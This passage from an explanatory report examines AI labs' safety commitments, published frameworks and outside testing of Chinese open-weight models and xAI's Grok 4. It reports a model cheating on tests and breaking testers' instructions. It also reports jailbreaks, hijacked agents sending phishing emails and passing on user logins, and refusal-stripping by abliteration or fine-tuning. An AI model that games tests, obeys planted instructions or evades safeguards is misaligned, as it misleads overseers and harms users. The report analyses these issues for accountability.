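These two results come mostly from the same six companies, since the July group was the six forum members plus Inflection. Inflection's score therefore gives a rough way to separate the effect of signing early from that of forum membership, and it was below the September average. Forum membership may have helped the others, because the forum publishes guidance on safety practice and its members share information about risks. Membership also directly earned most of the members' points on one indicator, but one point in 30 explains little of a gap of more than 30 percentage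 points. The members were also much larger than Inflection or, in Anthropic's case, had made safety research their purpose from the start.

### What companies promised in Seoul

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more specific. Signatories promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, explain how they chose those thresholds, and say what they would do if a model's risks reached them. They would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below the thresholds. They promised to publish all this in a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

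The full text, included in AGORA's database of AI policy documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also repeats most of the White House promises as "current best practices". Signatories affirmed that they would do external red-teaming and report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations. Mistral and xAI therefore made roughly the same promises that Anthropic and Inflection had made ten months earlier.

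The Seoul text applies to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This is wider than the July 2023 wording because it includes models that only equal the leading ones. But a lab whose best model trailed slightly could still argue that it had no frontier model and therefore nothing to put in a framework. The text provides for no penalty and no body to check compliance.

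Sixteen companies signed at the summit: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The UK government added more names on 7 February 2025, the week before the Paris summit, according to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI, bringing the total to twenty.

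| New lab | White House commitments | Seoul commitments | Framework by March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2023 | May 2024 | Yes, since September 2023 |
| Inflection | July 2023 | May 2024 | No |
| Mistral | No | May 2024 | No |
| xAI | No | May 2024 | Draft |
| MiniMax | No | February 2025 | No |
| 01.AI | No | February 2025 | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No |
| Moonshot | No | No | No |

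### Who published a framework

By March 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. METR put the remaining two, IBM and Samsung, in neither group. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

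Seven of the twenty signatories were founded in 2021 or later, and three of them (43%), Anthropic, Magic and xAI, had published. Nine of the thirteen older signatories (69%) had. These numbers are very small. If a company's age made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur by chance about one time in four.

The newcomers' record looks worse when Anthropic and Magic are excluded. Anthropic had published its framework eight months before the Seoul summit, so the summit cannot explain it. Magic had no deployed frontier model and is not a new entrant in the sense used here. Of the other five (Inflection, Mistral, xAI, MiniMax and 01.AI), only xAI had published a framework, which it still called a draft.

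Some of the other four had an excuse, since MiniMax and 01.AI joined the list only days before the deadline and Inflection no longer had much of a frontier programme to describe. But none of the six missing frameworks had appeared by December 2025, when METR still listed the same companies. Mistral has the weakest excuse among the newcomers because it signed at the original summit and kept building larger models. In June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, had still not published a framework.

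### What the frameworks contain

Publishing a framework satisfies the most visible part of the Seoul promise, but the frameworks vary greatly. Magic's *AGI Readiness Policy* covers cyberattacks, automated AI research, self-replication and possibly biological weapons. In it, Magic describes dangerous levels of ability for each and promises to develop detailed tests before deploying a frontier coding model. Postponing this harder work was reasonable for a startup without such a model, but it meant an outsider could learn little from the policy about how Magic would test.

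Cohere's framework concentrates on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory output. It excludes nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replication because Cohere considers studies of them "limited in their methodological maturity". That is a defensible view of the evidence, and few companies explain their exclusions. Still, the framework omits dangers that the White House had listed for Cohere and the other September signatories. METR found no thresholds for dangerous capabilities in the frameworks of Cohere, Naver or Nvidia. The Seoul text allows companies to define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimated risk, so METR's finding does not establish whether the three kept their promise.

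In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They derived the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governing the process. They scored each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and gave less credit for "we may" than for "we will".

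The median score was 18%. The table compares the scores with the number of elements each framework contains, out of the nine that METR looked for in its December 2025 survey.

| Framework | METR's elements, out of 9 | SaferAI score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% |
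| xAI | 6 | 16% |
| Nvidia | 5 | 16% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% |

The scores are low partly because the ratings use a demanding standard, based on practices that aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop. The ranking is more informative than the absolute scores. Anthropic, the oldest of the new labs, leads the table, while xAI and Magic are in the lower half, along with several much older companies. G42 came third, although it was not a leading developer. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which is a conflict of interest for the raters, but the result also suggests that a company can get a fairly good framework with outside help.

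Magic scored between 8% and 14% in all four groups, while xAI's scores varied more. xAI matched Google DeepMind on identifying risks, with 22%, and Anthropic on analysing them, with 21%. But it committed to very little on safeguards, where its score of 5% was the lowest of the twelve.

xAI's draft of February 2025 had gone further in one respect. According to Stelling and colleagues, it contained specific capability thresholds, which xAI left out of the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, had by then exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. Outsiders cannot tell whether that result prompted the change. Either way, a draft does not bind a company, so xAI could meet the Seoul deadline with thresholds and drop them six months later without formally breaking its own policy.

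Newcomers could draw on the better frameworks, which were public. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The largest gap was in governance, where the best available commitments added up to 75% and the median company scored 20%. Some governance commitments, such as naming an executive responsible for risk, require no new research. Companies that publish thin frameworks therefore probably do so because they do not want to be bound or do not consider the work urgent, rather than because they do not know what to write.

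These scores assess companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a company that promises much and does little scores higher than one with careful staff and a vague framework. Companies also earn credit more for having a commitment than for its quality, so a threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model would still count in their favor.

### The Chinese commitments

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments in May 2024. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba never signed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, reported that the organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit and argued that their absence did not necessarily show a lack of interest.

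In December 2024, China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which belongs to a government-affiliated research academy, released a separate set of safety commitments. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Baidu and Huawei also signed. DeepSeek signed just before its models became famous abroad.

AI Frontiers considers the China AI Industry Alliance's safety commitments a close match for the Seoul commitments. According to the summary in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), signatories should set up safety and risk management teams, test models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, increase transparency and support safety research. The summary doesn't mention risk thresholds or a deadline for publishing a framework, which are the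 parts of the Seoul text that outsiders can check most easily. A promise to test rigorously is hard to verify unless the company also publishes its tests.

### Whether signing changed conduct

If companies that sign safety commitments behave better than companies that don't, the commitments may have improved their conduct, or careful companies may be more likely to sign. The best way to tell is to compare each company's conduct before and after it signed. Wang and colleagues measured conduct only once, at the end of 2024, so their scores can't show whether it changed.

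The first launches give a rough baseline for two of the new labs. Anthropic gave no test results when it launched Claude, but by the end of 2024 it had met every indicator for red-teaming and public reporting. Its model card for Claude 2 came out shortly before it signed the commitments, however, so it was already moving that way. Inflection gave no red-teaming results when it launched Pi, and by the end of 2024 it had still published none that Wang and colleagues could credit. Signing seems to have made little difference in either case, although Anthropic may have prepared its card knowing what the White House was about to ask for.

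The timing of the Seoul frameworks is better evidence that a promise can have an effect. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three frameworks, and its March 2025 comparison covered twelve (METR, 2025), so most seem to have appeared between the promise and the deadline. Without a deadline, some companies would probably have published later or not at all. But other pressures were growing in the same months, as the EU was drafting a code that would call for similar documents. It is also unclear whether the deadline changed how companies tested as well as what they wrote.

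The closest comparison with good measurements comes from the American chemical industry. After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, public trust in the industry fell. In 1989 its main trade association created Responsible Care, a code of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. Companies assessed their own progress and reported it to the association each year, with no requirement for outside verification. By the time of the study, the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

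*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme worked. It used a federal inventory to which factories must report their toxic chemical releases, whether or not their owner belongs to the association. The data covered about 1,500 companies and 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996, both before and after the programme began.

Raw tonnage would have been misleading, because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others. King and Lenox therefore weighted each one by the inverse of the amount that triggers an emergency report when spilled. For arsenic that amount is one pound and for isopropyl alcohol 5,000 pounds, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry would be expected to emit in that year:

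relative emissions = actual weighted emissions − expected weighted emissions

A positive result means a facility is dirtier than its peers. King and Lenox averaged these results for each company, giving larger facilities more weight, and tracked the averages from year to year. In some models they also controlled for lasting differences between companies, in effect comparing each company with itself over time.

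Larger and better-known companies joined more often, presumably because they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector also joined more often. King and Lenox found no evidence that membership led companies to reduce their pollution faster. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can appear to adopt a standard without making the changes it requires. They call such membership a "smoke screen" because it makes poor performers look like good ones.

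Parts of this fit the AI commitments well. The Seoul text has no sanctions either, and Mistral remains on the list of signatories without having published a framework. The first companies to sign the White House commitments were also mostly large and well known. xAI's framework describes risks fairly well but contains very few firm safeguards, which resembles the outward form that King and Lenox describe.

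Responsible Care is a poor comparison when it comes to who joined. It attracted the dirtier companies, whereas the highest scorers among the White House signatories were in the first group to sign. Governments invited companies to make the AI commitments, and the White House started with the most prominent developers, so the order of signing is weak evidence of which companies were eager. King and Lenox could also measure pollution, which happens every day and which both members and non-members had to report. The AI commitments concern disasters that have not happened, and no public inventory records how close a company has come to one. Researchers can only score what companies disclose, so a lab that becomes more open will appear to become safer. Finally, statistical methods that work for 1,500 companies are of little use with only twenty.

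Responsible Care later changed. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports the industry's response that it had replaced the old codes and introduced a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King argues in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and on impartial checks of compliance. By 2025, groups such as SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute were putting some pressure on AI labs over their commitments, but they had no right to inspect a lab and depended on what it chose to publish or tell them.

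## DeepSeek-R1 and the Chinese open-weight labs, 2025 and 2026

DeepSeek was 18 months old when it released R1 with public weights on 20 January 2025, a month after signing the Chinese industry's safety commitments. R1 reasons at length in writing before it answers. On many mathematics and programming tests, it came close to o1, which OpenAI had released in full only the month before.

### R1's late safety report

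The paper that DeepSeek published with R1 is mainly about training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that now covers R1, summarises the method. DeepSeek first trained its base model on worked examples. It then gave the model problems to attempt, and a program rewarded correct answers, proper formatting and sticking to one language. DeepSeek combined the model's best answers with other material to make about 800,000 examples, and trained on those. It added rewards for being helpful and safe only in the final round.

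DeepSeek published no safety test results in January 2025. The only effect it reported from rewarding R1 for safety during training was a lower score on a Chinese test of factual knowledge, because R1 refused to answer some of the questions.

A peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper appeared in Nature in September 2025 with a statement on ethics and safety. DeepSeek was franker about its own product's risks than most developers have been. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company acknowledged that jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into answering requests it would normally refuse, could get R1 to produce plans for making explosives. It added that better reasoning makes such plans more workable, and that users could train the model's protections away.

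DeepSeek tested R1 on public and in-house safety benchmarks, in several languages and under jailbreak attacks. It rated the bare model's safety as "moderate", about level with the GPT-4o that OpenAI released in May 2024. With DeepSeek's risk control system, which screens conversations, the rating rose to "superior". But people who download the weights don't have to run the screening, so the "moderate" rating is the relevant one for an open release. The tests measured whether R1 would give harmful answers, but not how much it could help somebody build a weapon.

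This report came out eight months after DeepSeek released R1's weights. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. Academic researchers had published safety findings sooner. In April, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reported that R1 gave harmful responses to a substantial share of unsafe prompts. It also presented some evidence that R1 was much less safe than DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model, so the reasoning training may have weakened the safeguards. R1 could also write jailbreaks that worked on itself and on small models from Google and Meta.

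### What Moonshot and Z.ai published

Moonshot did somewhat better with Kimi K2, an open-weight model it released in July 2025. For the red-teaming section of K2's technical report, Moonshot used an open-source tool called Promptfoo to attack K2 and several DeepSeek and Alibaba models with harmful requests, some plain and others disguised. The exercise was inexpensive and largely automated, but Moonshot published how often each model resisted within weeks of K2's launch.

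Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, was founded in 2019, too early to count as a new entrant. It is included here because its GLM models led the open-weight field by mid-2026 and outsiders have tested them more thoroughly than any other Chinese models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) presents CAISI's own findings alongside Z.ai's. CAISI recorded that Z.ai had reported no benchmark results for cyberattack ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards.

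Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and presented its cyber results as a selling point. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists sixteen benchmarks, three of which concern finding or exploiting security flaws. GLM-5.3 solved 130 of the 869 tasks in ExploitGym when given six hours for each, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2 and 293 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai put these gains under the heading "Emergent Cyber Capability" and wrote that the ability had developed faster than it expected. It had also treated the cyber score of GLM-5, the first model in the series, as a measure of how good the model was.

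Z.ai ran these tests carefully. It set the model to maximum reasoning effort, placed it inside the test environment with the tools it needed, and restricted internet access so that it could not look up answers. This is better elicitation than some safety evaluations use, and the card therefore contains much of what a dangerous-capability evaluation needs. But Z.ai did not say who could do what harm with a model at this level, or what score would have stopped the release. It also gave no results for the model's refusals.

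Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the model's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, and meanwhile gave access only to selected security partners. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, said that to the best of their knowledge no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring protect only the version on Z.ai's own servers. Z.ai conceded that it would have no control over how people modified or used the model once the weights were public, according to Axios.

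Z.ai's delay resembles Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026 only to trusted defenders of critical software. Z.ai may have copied the trusted partners and the waiting period from Anthropic, but it did not keep its model closed. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary guardrails with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register to use the models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

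### How outsiders tested the models

Governments, mostly the US government, have published safety results that these developers left out. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (an updated R1) and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

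CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for its user. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow the planted instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

R1 had weak safeguards but little hacking ability to misuse. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, CAISI reported scores of 16.7% for the original R1, 40% for V3.1 and 73.5% for GPT-5. Weak safeguards would matter more as Chinese models improved.

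CAISI's next two evaluations focused on ability and did not report on safeguards. In December 2025, CAISI found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1, and weaker than GPT-5 at hacking. In May 2026, it found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, although DeepSeek reported results level with models only two months old. CAISI's estimate is more credible because it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and some were private, so DeepSeek could not have trained on those. If DeepSeek's figures were right, the case for testing V4 as a frontier model would be even stronger.

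GLM-5.2 was the first Chinese model whose safeguards CAISI examined in detail, and the results of two tests seem to contradict each other. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But when given ten tasks that involved building working attacks on real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never refused, through as many as 300 steps.

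The difference is in how the testers framed the request. GLM-5.2 had learned to recognise a stated bad intention, which an attacker can leave out. This may also be why the model did worse in tests by SaferAI, the nonprofit that scored companies' safety frameworks. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks. In CAISI's biology test, the model answered fewer sensitive questions than other Chinese models, but many more than American ones. That test measured whether answers were detailed, not whether they were correct.

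The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 before its weights were due for release, which is unusual for an open model. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the release date Moonshot had set. K3 attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

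UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone gave it a way in. They added that the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. Moonshot still went on to release the weights and a technical report, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

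MiniMax has received much less scrutiny than DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai. NIST lists no evaluation of a MiniMax model among the notices from CAISI, its AI centre, so outsiders know less about the company's safeguards.

### The objection that the tester is a rival

The US government has not claimed to be neutral about Chinese AI. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called them an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The centre has since added superintelligence to its name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among the centre's tasks guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and helping to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards".

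This mandate gives the centre a motive to find fault, which may affect its choice of questions more than the answers. The DeepSeek evaluation included cost comparisons and a test of how often models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives, neither of which has much to do with weapons or cyberattacks. The choice of models also matters, because CAISI has published far more about the safeguards of Chinese models than of American ones.

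CAISI's testing method also puts Chinese developers at a disadvantage. It downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers without any company filters, but it tested the American models' safeguards with the companies' filters switched on. This is a fair way to measure what an attacker can do with downloaded weights, but not to judge the chatbots that Z.ai or DeepSeek run themselves. CAISI acknowledged that tests through the companies' own services might give different results.

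The main findings are still credible. CAISI reported results that favour Chinese developers, such as V4's low cost and GLM-5.2's resistance to every publicly known hijacking attack CAISI tried. It also reproduced some of the developers' own scores to check that it was running their models properly. The academic study of R1 had similar results five months before CAISI's jailbreak tests, and DeepSeek's own "moderate" rating does little to rebut them.

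Several other groups, none of them Chinese, have tested GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Because Anthropic sells Claude, a direct competitor to GLM-5.3, its comparison deserves more suspicion than CAISI's.

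Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). That agrees with Z.ai's own figures. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 succeeded at some multistage attacks and, in separate tests, broke the testers' instructions.

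### What Chinese rules make the labs test

Chinese labs must go through a regulator before they launch a chatbot at home, which American labs did not have to do in 2025 and 2026. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

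A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out what the assessment should contain. It took effect in November 2025 and is formally voluntary, but providers can use it to judge what a regulator is likely to accept. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a random sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The 5% limit is a sensible guard against excessive refusals, which were a problem with Llama 2.

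Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content with both a visible notice and data hidden in the file. These labels help against deception but don't affect whether a model can assist an attack.

The standard barely covers weapons or loss of control, because it checks single answers against a list of forbidden content. A question about making a bomb could appear in the test bank under violence, but an assessor would record only whether the model refused, not how much it could help someone who got past the refusal. The standard also doesn't test what a model can do over hundreds of steps with a command line. GLM-5.2's behaviour shows that a model can refuse almost every openly malicious question and still build an exploit when asked neutrally.

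The rules also apply to the service and not to the weights. A lab has to register a chatbot to run it in China, but the assessment was never meant to cover a model that someone in another country downloads from an American website.

The rules seem to work where they apply. CAISI measured how often Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, and found about 26% agreement in Chinese but only 7% in English. Some of the difference may come from the Chinese text the model was trained on, but the result still suggests that labs can shape a model's behaviour quite precisely when a regulator demands it. This supports the explanation that labs test what they are required to test.

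The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, released by a government-backed Chinese committee in September 2025, covers the larger risks of weapons and loss of control, but it is guidance and doesn't require models to pass any test before release. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts thought regulation might soon change because models such as GLM-5.2 were catching up with the frontier so quickly.

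### Distillation and what it passes on

American officials and companies say that Chinese labs advanced quickly partly by distilling stronger American models. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

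In November 2026, Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reported that Chinese officials, in talks that July, had defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed US official called distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap between US and Chinese AI, while two people familiar with Chinese developers considered it one factor among several. Public evidence does not establish how much it contributed.

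Claims about particular models are weaker still. Researchers at Graphistry, a data analysis company, suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios's *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). They did not prove it, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios's request for comment.

A distilled model can also pick up the original's caution, because a student model that trains on refusals will learn to refuse, just as it learns from any other output. But a developer who wants a capable model has a strong incentive to filter refusals out of the training data as useless. The student also can't learn the separate filters that American companies run around their models, since those are not part of the model.

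There is some direct evidence that training on another model's outputs can weaken safeguards. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues took models that already refused harmful requests and trained them further on harmless examples. One dataset, Alpaca, consisted of answers that an OpenAI model had written. The models became more willing to answer harmful requests. Those models were much smaller and older than GLM-5.2, and a careful developer can restore refusals with more safety training, as Z.ai apparently did for openly malicious requests.

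Distillation might also limit what the student model can do. K3 did not achieve full control of the target in any of 41 exploit tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible reason. This is plausible because American companies' public models often block exploit work, so outsiders could collect few good examples to train on. If this explanation is right, safeguards against attackers also make it harder for other labs to copy the models' ability to build exploits.

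Any such protection did not last long. Axios reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, which does not require copying a stronger model. Because Z.ai trained the model to do this, "emergent" is an odd word for the resulting cyber ability.

### Does a follower add risk?

Developers that trail the leaders can argue that their models add little danger because equally capable models already exist. If a criminal could get the same help elsewhere, withholding one more model would mainly hurt honest users. Some safety frameworks, such as Meta's, allow for this argument.

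The measured lags all indicate that a more capable closed model existed when each open-weight one appeared. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier estimated a lag of four to eight months in general ability, based on outside data. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, using an index by the research group Epoch AI. The estimates use different tests, so they don't show a steady trend.

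But having an equally capable model in existence is no use to an attacker who cannot make it cooperate. The added risk of a release is

added risk = expected harm with the new model − expected harm without it

and the second term depends on what attackers can actually use. Filters and monitoring limit what they get from a closed model, whereas they can strip the refusals from an open one by retraining it or by abliteration, a technique that finds and disables the part of a model's internal activity that produces them. The fairer baseline for an open model is therefore somewhere between the best closed model and the best open one, because closed safeguards sometimes fail.

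The choice of baseline makes a large difference on ExploitBench, which scores how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws into working attacks. The government testers switched off the closed models' filters to measure their full ability.

| Model | Access | Score from government testers | Score from Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open weights, June 2026 | 21% to 24% | 24% |
| Kimi K3 | Open weights, July 2026 | 32% | 32% |
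| Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | Open weights, August 2026 | – | 54% |
| Mythos Preview | Restricted, April 2026 | 57% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | – | 77% |
| Fable 5 | Closed | – | 78% |

Z.ai's scores are close to the governments' for the models both tested, so it is reasonable to compare the last two columns. GLM-5.3 scored no higher than the best closed model, but it scored 22 points higher than Kimi K3, which had been the best open model a month earlier. These scores don't measure harm, but it matters whether an equally capable open model was already available. Most open releases add little because they score below the best existing open model, but that argument fails for the few that set a new open record.

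The argument that an equal model already exists fails most clearly when an open model catches up with one that an incumbent had withheld. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to defenders because it could build attacks, and by late September those defenders had found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months after Mythos Preview, and it scored only three points lower. Most attackers had no equal model before then, because only the chosen organisations could use Mythos Preview. However, Barry's estimate would put GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of early 2026, before Mythos Preview, which suggests that it may have caught up on building exploits but not across all cyber skills.

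Open weights can also become more dangerous after release. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and further training alone more than doubled the ExploitBench score in two months. Most criminals lack Z.ai's staff and computing power, but a government's hackers might not, and they could have started from the GLM-5.2 weights in June. AISI and CAISI tested the models largely as released, without removing refusals or training them further, so their results are lower bounds on what the models can do.

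Low prices also add to the danger. AISI estimated that a long run of its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro didn't get as far as the others, but at about a dollar per attempt, an attacker can afford many failed attempts.

Followers have a good argument that open models benefit defenders, who are also blocked by the safeguards on closed models. Axios reported that when Hugging Face investigated a break-in by OpenAI's models, American models declined to help, so it used GLM-5.2. Z.ai claims that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Defenders can also run an open model privately and know that nobody will withdraw it. These benefits could outweigh the added risk of a particular release, but judging that requires estimates of both, and Z.ai published only the scores that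 made GLM-5.3 look capable.

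## xAI from Grok 4 to Grok 4.7, 2025 and 2026

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card. Even the short card for Grok-1 in 2023 had mentioned adversarial testing, whereas xAI launched Grok 4 with no account of its safety tests at all. The company kept the weights on its own servers, so it could at least add safeguards after launch, and it soon had to.

The day before the launch, Grok had posted antisemitic messages on X, Musk's social network. In the launch livestream, Musk and his researchers presented benchmark scores and an advanced mathematics problem but did not mention the posts, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). xAI soon acknowledged two more faults, in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes. When asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the internet and picked up a viral meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler". When asked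 for its opinion on a subject, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said about it. A tester could have found either fault by asking a one-line question.

### The dispute over the missing card

Samuel Marks of Anthropic publicly called the release reckless, and Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety and directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, replied that the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations on Grok 4, but he gave no results. If he was right, xAI had tested the model and not published the findings, although it had affirmed at Seoul that it would report publicly on its models' capabilities and limitations.

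The critics worked for competitors, and the established labs' record that spring was poor. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, arguing that it was not a frontier model. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) compared xAI's omission with other labs' late reports. xAI could not make OpenAI's argument, because it was advertising Grok 4 as "the most intelligent model in the world". xAI's delay was also about twice as long as Google's.

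### The August card and framework

xAI published a card and a Risk Management Framework on 20 August, six weeks after the launch. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is seven pages long and much more informative than anything the company had published about safety before. It covers refusals, hijacking, deception, political bias, and knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. xAI named biology as its greatest concern, because Grok 4 scored well above human experts on some tests. It had therefore installed filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons.

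The results apply to the versions of Grok 4 that customers were using in August. xAI did not say which of the safeguards had been in place on 9 July, so the card doesn't show whether the model was safe at launch. Much of the protection came from a system prompt containing xAI's refusal policy and a warning about jailbreaks. xAI reported that this prompt sharply reduced harmful answers. Mistral had relied on a similar instruction in 2023 but left developers to add it. By contrast, xAI adds a fixed safety prompt for developers, according to its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated 19 September, the day it released that smaller model.

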